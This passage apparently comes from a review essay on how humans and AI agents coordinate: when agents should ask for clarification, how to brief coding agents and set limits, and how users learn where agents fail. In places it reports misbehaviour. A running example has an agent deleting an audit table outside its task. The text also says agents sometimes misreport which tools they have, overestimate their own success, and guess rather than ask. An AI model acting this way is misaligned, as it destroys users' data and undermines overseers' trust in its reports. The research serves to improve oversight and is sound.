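Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents give separate scores at each step for their confidence in their next action and for how much the request left open. An agent had to ask for clarification if the second score reached 0.5. Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks after removing details from half of the requests. On average, the separate score identified the incomplete requests better than a single confidence score did, but it was still far from reliable. GPT-5.1 asked about only one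 in ten of the incomplete shopping requests. The extra scoring may also have distracted the agents, whose average success across all the tasks fell from 28.6 to 27.0 per cent.

The clearest evidence about intent comes from data science. For *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) took tasks that asked an agent to predict one column of a table, gave that column a vague name and added a decoy column with the same spread of values. In a bicycle-hire table, for example, they renamed "count" to "val_1", called the decoy "val_2" and told the agent to predict "value". Nothing in the data showed which column the user meant, so a well-calibrated agent would have been about 50 per cent sure of either. With the times from the date example, staying silent would then lose 30 minutes on average, while asking would take 5.

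The five models built their predictions on the wrong column in 39 to 63 per cent of these tasks and told the user about the ambiguity in at most 4 per cent. The researchers had not invited them to ask, which may partly explain why they rarely raised it. When GPT-5.4 could ask one question and received a truthful answer, its score rose from 0.32 to 0.52, compared with 0.61 under the original instructions. But across the whole benchmark, which also included tasks with an unstated measure of success, no model reliably asked when it needed to and refrained when it didn't. Models asked needless questions when prompts encouraged asking, and left out useful ones when prompts discouraged it.

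More reasoning does not seem to fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Claude Code running a Haiku model asked more often as the user's intent became vaguer, peaking at 63 per cent of runs, but it asked in only 50 per cent when the intent was vaguest. Newer models have since replaced most of those studied, and the figures may be better now.

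Good calibration would not be enough by itself. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a system that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which cases will go wrong. Suppose asking a question takes 5 minutes, a mistake wastes 60, and an agent is right 99 per cent of the time on half of its requests and 61 per cent on the other half. If it reports 80 per cent for all of them, it will always ask. If it can tell the two kinds apart, it will ask only about the harder half, and the average time lost per request will fall from 5 minutes to 2.8.

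### Messages in a longer job

The date example involves one decision. In a longer job, a message can change what the partner does next, the partner may learn the same fact another way, and a second interruption straight after the first is more annoying.

Milind Tambe's STEAM, described in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), applied the rule to teams of software agents that begin and end each joint task together. STEAM builds on joint intentions theory, in which team members commit to reaching mutual belief about the state of their task. Tambe observed that this commitment does not always require a message, because the others may already know. A STEAM agent compares the expected utility of communicating with that of staying silent, given the cost of the message, the penalty for acting without the team and the probability that the information is already common ground.

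The same reasoning applies when a coding agent notices that a developer's colleague has started a data migration. If conflicting changes would set the developer back 60 minutes and a warning takes 1 minute to read, the warning is worth sending unless the agent is more than about 98 per cent sure that the developer already knows.

STEAM decides about one message at a time, which does not guarantee the best policy for the whole job. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) presents a framework for measuring how far a team's communication policy falls short of the best possible one. The framework extends the economic theory of teams to situations that change over time and in which members can communicate. Pynadath and Tambe used it to measure the shortfall for two leading versions of joint intentions theory and to work out how hard the best policy is to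 compute.

### CommPlan and the shared kitchen

In *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020), Unhelkar, Li and Shah applied the rule to a whole job using CommPlan, a planner for robots that work alongside people. A person and a robot arm prepared four meals. The person made sandwiches while the robot poured juice, and they could not safely use the same spot at once. The robot could say what it was about to do, ask where the person was going, or tell the person where to make the next sandwich.

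CommPlan treats talking as another kind of action. Its developers first described the task and its rewards, including penalties for collisions and for every moment that passed. They then learned how people move around the kitchen from recordings of three people working without communication. They had no recordings of people responding to the robot, so they set the probabilities of those responses by hand. For example, they assumed a person would answer a question 90 per cent of the time.

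They also penalized frequent messages heavily. In the kitchen, a message sent t seconds after the previous one carried a penalty of 15^(1 − t/3) points if t was less than 3, and 1 point otherwise. The penalty was therefore 15 points for a message sent immediately after another, and about 4 points for one sent 1.5 seconds later.

The planner combines these parts into a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which the decision-maker cannot see everything that matters. Here, the robot cannot see where the person intends to go. The model had about 31 million states, and every 0.3 seconds the robot chose among 13 moves and messages by estimating how each would affect the rest of the job.

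Fifteen people each worked with three versions of the robot. One stayed silent. Another followed hand-written rules, such as asking a question if every destination seemed less than 35 per cent likely. The third used CommPlan.

| Robot | Team score | Time (seconds) | Robot's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

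CommPlan scored significantly better than either of the other robots. Neither the times nor the participants' ratings of the robots differed significantly. The robot with hand-written rules is the most useful comparison, because it sent only one message fewer than CommPlan on average and still did slightly worse than the silent robot. The benefit therefore came from working out the effect of each message rather than from having a sensible list of occasions for speaking. The team score leaves out the cost of the messages, but five or six well-spaced messages would have taken only five or six points off the score.

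### When the partner is overloaded

Each message is a greater burden on a busy person, who may also take in less of it. Fan and Yen (2007), in *Realistic Cognitive Load Modeling for Enhancing Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Collaboration*, had agents estimate how busy their human partners were. Cells in a table flashed briefly, and each person had to mark the ones they remembered while also deciding what to share with the team. The agents used a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of observations, to estimate each person's load on a five-point scale from the number of cells they had recalled over recent steps.

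Thirty people took part, in teams of four human-agent pairs. Teams that used the load estimates built up more shared information than teams that ignored them, and the advantage grew with the number of messages they could send. Fan and Yen's fuller account, *Modeling cognitive loads for evolving shared mental models in human-agent collaboration* (2011), reports the same pattern.

The design guaranteed some of this benefit, because Fan and Yen programmed the agents to discard incoming messages when their pair was overloaded. They also measured the share of the team's information that all members held, although partners need compatible models more than identical ones. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can make some use of load estimates than that sending less improves the work.

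In the date example, suppose the developer is dealing with a server failure. A question now takes up 15 minutes, reading the note takes 3, and the developer would catch a wrong assumption only 30 per cent of the time. If the agent is 80 per cent confident, the expected loss is 12 minutes whether it stays silent or states its assumption, and 15 minutes if it asks. If the dates can wait, the agent would do better to work on something else and ask when the failure is over.

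### What open-ended work does not supply

An agent can only assign probabilities to interpretations it has thought of. If the agent in the database case never considered that "clean up" might mean merging duplicates, it would calculate that asking about the phrase had no value. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents a fixed set of possible actions and questions, but a developer's request does not come with such a set.

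No one has good figures for the costs either. Unhelkar and colleagues set the costs by hand and found this harder as they gave the robot more things to say. Dong and colleagues assigned the same cost to every question and described modelling people's mental effort as an open problem. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, measures how much agents gain per question but not the cost to the user.

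CommPlan also assumes that both partners can see the whole state of the task, that the goal is known and fixed, and that each partner understands every message exactly. In a software project, neither partner sees everything, and developers often discover what they want by looking at the result. The partners also have to establish that they have understood each other's messages, which takes effort that the formulas omit. A developer may not know the answer to a question, such as which date format the finance department needs, whereas the simulated user in *Ambig-DS* could always answer a relevant question.

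Horvitz suggested letting designers or users set the thresholds directly, so that the rule can be used without most of these numbers. One such threshold is "Ask before deleting anything you cannot restore". It applies however confident the agent is, because a mistake discovered after the deletion could do serious harm. The agent still has to recognise which deletions it cannot undo.

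## Agreeing on the goal, the plan and the limits before work starts

A rule such as "Ask before deleting anything you cannot restore" is most useful if the agent receives it before opening the database. Most other points are also easiest to settle before work starts. A sensible order is to state the purpose and what counts as done, find out what information is missing, draft a plan, set limits on what the agent may do without asking, and write down what was agreed.

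In the database case, the whole briefing was "Clean up the customer database." A better one might read:

> Support staff phone some customers twice because the customer table contains duplicate records. Merge them so that each customer appears once, and put all dates in year-month-day order. You are done when no two records share an email address and the billing tests pass. If two records disagree on a phone number, keep the newer one. People who share a street address but not an email address are separate customers. Work on a copy, and send me the list of merges before you change the live table. Do not delete or empty any table, and ask me before you change anything outside the customer table.

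The developer would not have to think of all this alone. The sentences about phone numbers and street addresses could come from questions the agent asks after looking at the records. The last sentence would have saved the audit table, but the test for "done" would not have, because the billing tests can pass without that table. A developer has to state limits separately because a test of success seldom covers the things that nobody meant to touch.

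Few people write a message like this in one attempt. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Fussell and Krauss in which speakers began with minimal descriptions and relied on the listener's feedback to fill them out. That works well if the listener gives feedback.

### How often language models ask

Early chat models did very little to check or build shared understanding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people in 300 conversations in which one person was giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for a donation. At each of that person's turns, the model was given the conversation so far and wrote the next message. Its messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. Teachers asked for clarification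 in 3.8 per cent of their messages, compared with 0.6 per cent for the model. People giving emotional support did so in 3.1 per cent of theirs, and the model never did. Shaikh and colleagues concluded that preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that people rate more highly, was part of the cause.

In a later study of logs of real conversations, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that people asked for clarification in 6 per cent of turns, compared with 2 per cent for the models they were talking to. The people and models had different roles in these conversations, so the figures don't compare how they do the same job. In another set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, that person also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of turns.

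Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns when the assistant was a model and in 3 per cent when it was a person, although the tasks were not the same. The models often covered several possibilities at once instead of asking. Forty-five per cent of their replies contained more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5 per cent of the human assistants' replies. In one of the logs, the chance that a user would have to correct or rephrase something rose from 12 per cent at the start to 30 per cent after a turn in which the user had already done so.

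Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 opening requests, some of which called for a question. The models responded correctly to 96 per cent of the requests that needed no question, but to only 2 per cent of those that did. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 54 per cent overall when a second model predicted which requests would cause trouble and added an instruction to ask. Models without that help averaged 23 per cent. A similar predictor had selected the test requests, which will have inflated Llama's score, but the result still suggests that the models could ask questions and mostly failed to recognise when they should. All the models in the test are now old.

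### Removing details from software tasks

Software is a good place to study missing information, because researchers can delete a detail from a request and run tests to see whether the agent recovered it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 real bug reports, removing details such as error messages and code samples. An agent received the full report, the short report, or the short report plus access to a simulated user who had the full one.

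Asking questions helped every model. With the short report and questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 per cent as many problems as it did with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B solved only 54 per cent as many. But the researchers had required the agents to ask questions in that experiment. In a second experiment, they gave each agent either a full or a short report and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions.

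| Model and instruction | Short reports with no question | Full reports with a needless question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it may ask | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told that asking is critical | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, told that asking is critical | 100% | 0% |

An instruction to ask questions made one model fairly good at judging when to ask, made another ask about nearly everything, and had no effect on a third. Anyone who copies such an instruction from one agent to another should check how it affects the new agent.

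The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 asked the user roughly four questions and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they gained nearly the same amount of information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to Sonnet reading the code first and then asking only for what it could not find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know.

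The newest models still perform much worse when requirements are missing. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent begins with an incomplete request and some project files. It can question a simulated client without limit, and then has to write the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every test. For two of the cheaper models, the researchers also measured success when the agent could ask no questions and when it was given the complete requirements.

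| Tasks solved | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Of the nine models that went through the questioning, GPT-6 Astra did best with 67 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60. The agents decided when to stop asking questions, and stopped early. By then, depending on the model, the client had fully explained only 34 to 54 per cent of the requirements missing from the original request.

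An agent can also misunderstand an answer. Li and colleagues tested for this by copying each agent's session after the questioning. One copy wrote the software while the other answered questions about what the client wanted. The second copy gave wrong answers about 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully explained. The first copy's software passed the tests for 86 to 91 per cent of the requirements that the second copy had described correctly, but for only 34 to 68 per cent of those it had described wrongly.

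A developer can do the same thing with little effort by having the agent restate the job before it starts. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 16 interviews with designers and developers, reports that practitioners already have models restate assumptions and summarise the state of the task. They also narrow the task and fix the format of the output. An agent can still restate the job correctly and then do it wrong. In one of the Upwork tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error when it received malformed data, but the code it wrote turned the malformed data into a valid empty list and carried on.

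Real clients will be harder to question than this simulated one, because a busy person answering from memory has neither the complete requirements at hand nor a second model checking each reply. The simulated client had both, and the checker still sent back 561 of its 4,418 replies, just over half of which contained a mistake.

### Asking before building

Li and colleagues found that two models solved more tasks when they had to finish asking questions before they started coding. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49 per cent of the tasks this way, compared with 26 per cent when it could mix questions with coding. For GLM-5.3 Flash the figures were 39 and 13 per cent. Both models also understood the requirements less well at the end when they could ask throughout. The researchers suspect that the agents confused assumptions they had already dropped with what the client had since told them.

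Late information caused similar trouble in *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced the full instructions for 75 programming tasks with a simulated user who opened with a vague request, inspected the code and revealed the requirements gradually. They modelled this user on the terse, fussy senior developers common in logs of real coding sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51 per cent of the tasks with full instructions and 27 per cent with the simulated user, at more than twice the cost. GPT-5.5 fell from 48 to 25 per cent. About a third of the labels the researchers gave to failures were for requirements that the agent had been told earlier but never built.

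How much a delay matters depends on what information is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* tested this by withholding one piece of information and supplying it at a chosen point in the job. The figures below are from tasks in which agents use online tools, and they give the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
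|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns the goal almost at once does nearly as well as one that knew it from the start, but most of the benefit of learning it is gone a third of the way through the work. Information about inputs, such as which file to read, loses its value more slowly, perhaps because agents can find some of it themselves. The samples were small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. The large early drop is still a good reason to begin a briefing with the goal. Left to decide when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, on average about halfway through the work, too late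 to get most of the benefit of learning the goal. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The agent still does not have to ask all its questions before it starts exploring. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and an agent could notice most of them only by exploring. One request was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11 per cent when it had only the written request.

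The two results are consistent if the agent reads first, then asks questions, then builds. The Upwork tasks followed this order, since the agents could inspect the project files during the questioning but could not yet write code. In the database case, an agent with read-only access could find the conflicting phone numbers and the unexplained audit table before the developer agreed to anything.

Some gaps will still appear halfway through the work, and agents have handled those badly. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39 per cent when it had to notice the gaps and ask. On the programming tasks it fell from 69 to 9 per cent, and GPT-5.4 fell from 67 to 1. The scoring was deliberately strict, since an agent could not pass without closing every gap. The results also show that giving an agent a way to ask is not enough. Trinh and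 colleagues point out that Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes, but the agents rarely used them at the right time.

### Planning together

A draft plan, like the list of eleven tables to drop, lets the developer catch a misunderstanding that neither partner would have thought to ask about. Some systems make the plan a shared document. In *Cocoa*, a system for scientific researchers (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a person and an agent write the steps together, divide them up and carry them out in the same document.

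People may not spot the mistakes in a plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out. About half of the participants could edit the plan, and about half could check and correct each action as the agent took it, so there were four groups. Three of the six plans were good, and three had flaws the researchers knew about.

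Editing clearly helped with only one of the three flawed plans. That plan put two currency exchanges into a single step, and because the agent performed one action per step, it always left out the second exchange. Nobody who had to accept the plan got the right result, whereas 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it did. Editing did not improve the other two flawed plans, and it made all three good ones worse. The largest drop was on a task that involved setting and changing an alarm, where success fell from 95 to 75 per cent when the agent carried out the plan on its own. People who edited plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

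Participants trusted flawed plans almost as much as good ones. Among those who could not edit the plans, between 79 and 97 per cent said they trusted each flawed plan to give a correct outcome, compared with 81 to 97 per cent for the good plans. Being able to edit did not make people any better at telling the two apart. Everyone saw a plan, so the experiment could not measure how much a plan adds to trust.

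The currency task suggests why. The plan mentioned both exchanges and read well. To see the problem, participants had to remember from the tutorial that the agent performs only one action per step. They were checking the plan against the task, but the flaw lay in how this agent would carry it out. The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which wrote worse plans than current models do, and recruited people online to do tasks that were not their own. A developer reading a plan for their own database would know more and care more. But current models write longer plans, and their flaws are probably less obvious.

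It therefore seems best to use a plan to check what the agent is trying to do, and to be slower to rewrite steps that seem odd but not wrong. A plan is also easier to judge if each step comes with a result that someone can check. For example, "tidy the remaining tables" is too vague to check, but someone can test whether "after this step, every table except the customer table has the same contents as before."

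### What the agent may not do without asking

Most of these experiments score whether the requested work is correct, so they give little evidence on whether agents respect limits. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* comes closest, since one of the things it withheld was a rule or threshold that the work had to meet. On code-repair tasks, the chance of success in three attempts was 56 per cent if the agent never learned the rule, 81 per cent if it learned it early and 68 per cent if it learned it 90 per cent of the way through. A forgotten rule of this kind is therefore worth passing on late, unlike a forgotten goal, except when the agent has already broken it in a way that can't be undone, such as by deleting a table.

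A limit on the result covers more than a limit on one action. If the developer only forbids the agent to "delete tables", the agent might still overwrite every row with blanks. Telling it to leave all other tables unchanged rules out both. The developer should also back up the most important limits with permissions, because an agent can lose track of an instruction over a long job, as happened with requirements in *SWE-INTERACT*. An account that can read the finance tables but not write to them will protect the audit table even if the agent forgets the limit.

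### Writing it down for next time

Much of a briefing also applies to the next job, so developers often put those parts in a standing instruction file that the agent loads at the start of every session. The 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues mentioned earlier made the case for these files look weaker, because it found that context files raised costs and did not generally improve success.

The teams that Lindley and colleagues studied kept shared files for reasons that a success rate would not capture. One scientific team stored its notes, data definitions and specifications together so that an agent could connect one study with another and did not have to start from nothing each time. The specifications were instructions for the agent and also short documents that the team's members, who were rarely in the same place, could all read. The team wrote them by having the agent ask its members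 questions until the plan was final.

The two findings are compatible. An instruction such as "Never change the finance tables" makes no difference to the success rate on tasks that do not involve those tables, but it may be the most valuable line in the file. Many instruction files also describe where things are in the code, which is probably less useful because newer agents can find that out for themselves. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67 per cent of the problems when it had asked for and received file locations and 61 per cent when it had not, while Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with them. (The agents chose when to ask, so the problems in the two groups may have differed.) A good file would therefore include only what the agent cannot find out for itself, such as who must approve a deletion and why a table that looks unused exists.

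Files also go out of date. Lindley and colleagues kept their team's goals and specifications in a repository that their agents consulted first. The written goals often stayed the same while the team's thinking changed in meetings, so the agents were working from old intentions. The repository also held transcripts of those meetings, but there were 186 of them. It helps if each entry has a date and the name of someone who can say whether it still holds.

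### The case against asking more

Every question takes someone's time, and the calculation in the previous section shows that an agent should often state an assumption or simply act instead. Agents that ask more questions do not always ask better ones. On the programming tasks in *HiL-Bench*, only 26 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's questions concerned one of the planted gaps. Trinh and colleagues designed the benchmark's main score to penalise irrelevant questions. An agent that found 80 per cent of the gaps by asking 50 questions would score less than 15 out of 100 because, they note, using it would be slower than doing the work by hand.

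The burden grows when one person runs several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses this case with a model in which an agent can search for missing information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or queue a question for a human manager. In the model, an agent with plenty of other work can ask sooner than one with little, adding to the demand on the manager's time, presumably because waiting for an answer delays its work so little. A rule that makes sense for each agent can therefore leave the manager with a long queue of questions.

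Frequent requests for permission can also make review less careful. If the agent in the database case asked before each of 200 harmless merges, the developer would soon approve them without reading, and would probably approve the deletion of the audit table the same way. The briefing above avoids this by having the agent give the developer one list of merges and ask separately only about changes outside the customer table.

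Training can ease the tradeoff between asking too many questions and too few. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, small by current standards, using a reward based on both the gaps it found and the share of its questions that were relevant. The model improved on both measures and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between database work and programming in both directions. Until agents in general use are that selective, the developer can get some of the same effect by asking the agent to look around first and then send one short batch of questions, each with the answer it will assume if it gets no reply.

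## Learning what the partner can do and where it fails

Developers learn which parts of a job an agent is likely to get wrong mostly by working with it, since a briefing covers only what the developer wants. After a few weeks, a developer might notice that the agent merges duplicate records correctly except when two people in one household share a phone number, and from then on check only those cases.

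*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an AI system's error boundary as a function that marks each case as one the system gets right or one it gets wrong. The user's mental model is another such function, based only on the features the user can see. Where the two differ, the user will either accept a wrong answer or waste time redoing a right one.

### Which boundaries people can learn

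Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours passed along an assembly line, and an AI system named Marvin judged whether each was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so the only thing worth learning was when Marvin failed. By the reasoning behind Horvitz's thresholds, a worker should accept whenever Marvin is more than 16 / (16 + 4) = 80 per cent likely to be right.

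On average, workers came closer to the best possible score as they played, but the learning could be uneven. Marvin, the AI partner, was wrong about every small circle. One worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to overrule it on those too. The worker treated all small circles alike only after another mistake on a red one.

Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as small circles, than when it failed on two, such as small circles and red squares. Scores also generally fell as the objects had more visible features, because there were more patterns to consider.

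The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In some conditions, Marvin was wrong about only 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern, but always right about those that did not. Workers still improved, and eventually all of them made the best choice. In another condition, Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15 per cent of those that did not. The share of workers choosing correctly stayed close to half, perhaps partly because they had little to gain. Outside the pattern, accepting was still the right choice, but it earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions.

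Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. This probably also removed some people who tried but never found the pattern, so the experiment is better evidence about which boundaries are easier to learn than about how well people learn them.

A coding agent's strengths and weaknesses are harder to learn than Marvin's. The agent may handle the same request well one day and badly the next, and workers barely improved in a similar experimental condition. Marvin's users also saw the result of every choice immediately, whereas a developer may not learn of a bad merge until a customer complains months later.

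### When an update breaks what the user has learned

In a companion study the same year, Bansal and colleagues found that updating an AI system to a more accurate version can make the team perform worse. The new version may fail on cases where users have learned to trust the old one.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 merges, 20 of which involve households. The old version gets all 20 households wrong and the other 80 merges right. The developer knows this and checks the households. The new version gets 90 merges right, but it gets five households and five ordinary records wrong. The table uses the scoring from the assembly-line game, with 4 points for accepting a correct merge, −16 for accepting a wrong one and 0 for checking.

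| | Correct merges by the agent | Merges the developer checks | Errors accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 20 | 0 | 320 |
| New version, same habits | 90 | 20 | 5 | 220 |
| New version, boundary relearned | 90 | 10 | 0 | 360 |

After the update, the agent gets ten more merges right in every hundred, but the developer's score has fallen by almost a third. Someone who accepted everything without checking would have gone from 0 points to 200. The experienced user loses points and may not notice, because results have improved on the households the developer still checks.

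Bansal and colleagues recommend training new versions of a model to avoid new errors on cases where users have learned to trust it. A developer who rents a commercial model can't do that, but after an update can go back to checking a sample of all its output until the new pattern of errors is clear.

People may not have much time to learn what a model can do and where it fails before another replaces it. Studies from 2026 described above tested four versions of Claude Opus (4.5, 4.6, 4.8 and 5). The *Ambig-SWE* experiments also showed that models respond differently to the same instruction to ask questions, so a briefing that suits one model may not suit its replacement.

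*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that users' mental models fall behind the agents they use. Sixteen users of coding agents each supplied a recording of one of their sessions. The researchers used each recording to build a simulated user, then replayed part of the session with three agents, for up to three turns each. Fifteen participants agreed that the replays had taught them something new about the agents. The most common lesson, for 12 of them, was that a smaller and cheaper model was good enough for their session. Eight saw that the agents differed in how they worked with the user, which could affect which agent they preferred.

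These users had therefore underestimated what the small models could do. But the users reported these lessons themselves, and three turns are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in fifty jobs. Someone using replays to learn where a new model fails should choose old sessions that went wrong or nearly did.

### Practising the partner's job

People are slow to learn by trial and error where an agent fails. The simplest alternative is to tell them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test their AI systems on different kinds of cases and show users the results. For the database agent, users might be told that it is "wrong about one household in four". The figures should come from tests rather than from the agent's own account, since agents sometimes misreport even which tools they have.

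Human teams also use cross-training, in which members practise each other's jobs. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) tried it with 36 people and an industrial robot in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*. Each person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. People preferred different orders, and some wanted to place all the screws before any drilling began. The researchers deliberately started the robot with a plan that conflicted with each person's preference.

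One group trained in a virtual workshop by swapping roles. In the first phase of each round, the person placed screws while the robot drilled and updated its estimates of what the person would do next. In the second, the person drilled and the robot placed screws the way it had learned to expect from the person. The robot treated the person's drilling as a demonstration of what it should do and revised its plan. People in the other group always placed screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad.

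| | Swapped roles | Rated the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's planned actions that matched the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Time both were moving at once | 5.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.2 s | 10.2 s |
| Trust in the robot to act rightly, out of 5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The two timings come from the real task after training and cover only the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while the robot was drilling the previous one. Those who had swapped roles with the robot waited 29 per cent less than those who had only given it ratings. Nikolaidis and Shah give 41 per cent, which is how much longer the ratings group waited. Some people in the ratings group stood back from the robot while it moved.

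It is less clear who learned what. The first row measures whether the robot had learned the person's preference, and a demonstration conveys a preference more fully than a rating does. The robot would probably have learned much of this from watching the person drill, even if the person had learned nothing from the swap. The shorter waits are better evidence that the people had learned about the robot, since some people waited because they weren't sure what it would do next. But others waited because the robot had learned the wrong order.

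In the nearest equivalent with a coding agent, the developer would merge twenty difficult records by hand while the agent watched, and the agent would then write the briefing for the next batch. The agent would see how the developer treats households, and its briefing would show the developer what it had learned. The screw-drilling task is too simple a basis for predicting how well this would work.

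### Negotiating who takes which cases

Once partners have some idea of each other's weak spots, they can divide the work accordingly. *Interaction of Thoughts* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 40 students who labelled pictures together with an image classifier. The researchers had degraded the pictures, for example by blurring them, rotating them or adding noise, and the classifier had a fixed accuracy for each combination of these changes.

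The students first labelled 120 pictures, saw the correct answers and listed the kinds they found hard. They then labelled 180 with the classifier's help, and a warning sign marked the pictures that, according to each student's own list, a person should handle. Finally, they labelled another 180 using a list that combined each student's assessment with the classifier's. They could revise the list after every 30 pictures.

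The merging rule that worked best kept whatever two entries had in common. For example, if the student had listed "rotated and blurred" and the classifier had listed "rotated and noisy", the student would get every rotated picture. If the entries had nothing in common, the system kept the student's entry.

Teams labelled pictures more accurately with the merged list than with the student's own. Even counting negotiation time, they also took nearly 25 per cent less time per picture than when the student saw the classifier's labels without any division of work. At the end of the last stage, the students saw only the pictures on the merged list, and the classifier labelled the rest on its own. This was still more accurate than having the student check every picture without a list.

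Every student used the merged list last, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although a pilot study had suggested that the effect of practice was negligible. A bigger obstacle to copying the method is that the classifier had data on its own accuracy, because it had processed the first 120 pictures with the correct answers. Language-model agents, by contrast, tend to overestimate their own success. A developer negotiating with such an agent should therefore base the list on a record of which past jobs needed correction, not on the agent's self-assessment.

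### The agent's model of the person

An agent can also learn about its user by inferring what they want, know and intend, an ability researchers often call theory of mind. It can learn much of what it needs from earlier conversations, such as which library a developer prefers or how many questions they will tolerate.

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent whose only job is to model the user. The second agent stores past sessions in full, analyzes each one, and combines the analyses into a profile of the user's preferences and style. The coding agent can consult the second agent when a request is unclear. For example, if a developer asks for a web scraper, the second agent can look up which library the developer chose last time.

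To test this, the researchers derived 15 developer profiles from 453 real sessions and had a language model play each developer. The simulated developers gave vague versions of 500 software problems and varied in patience, with some willing to answer only one question. Using Claude Sonnet 4, the pair of agents solved 59.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 18.1 per cent for an ordinary coding agent with no model of the user. (The paper's introduction gives slightly lower figures for both.) In a second test, with vague requests but no history to learn from, the pair solved 63.4 per cent and the ordinary agent 51.9 per cent, a much smaller gap.

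The history therefore seems to account for most of the benefit. But this comparison can't separate the benefit of modelling the user from that of being able to look things up in old sessions. The simulated developers also followed fixed profiles, which makes them easier to learn than people who change their minds.

Seventeen professional developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks and accepted at least part of 86 per cent of its 174 suggestions. Some of these, such as adding tests for a new function or keeping edits small, are advice most developers would accept from anyone, and no comparison group received suggestions written without a profile. The study therefore shows that developers found the suggestions acceptable, but not that the agent understood the developers.

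A better model of the user does not always improve the joint result. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers in a simulated kitchen with an agent built on GPT-4o mini. Each person played three games with a version that inferred the player's intentions from their actions and messages and adjusted its behaviour, and three with a version that did not. The researchers also varied who could send messages. The figures below are averages of each player's best score.

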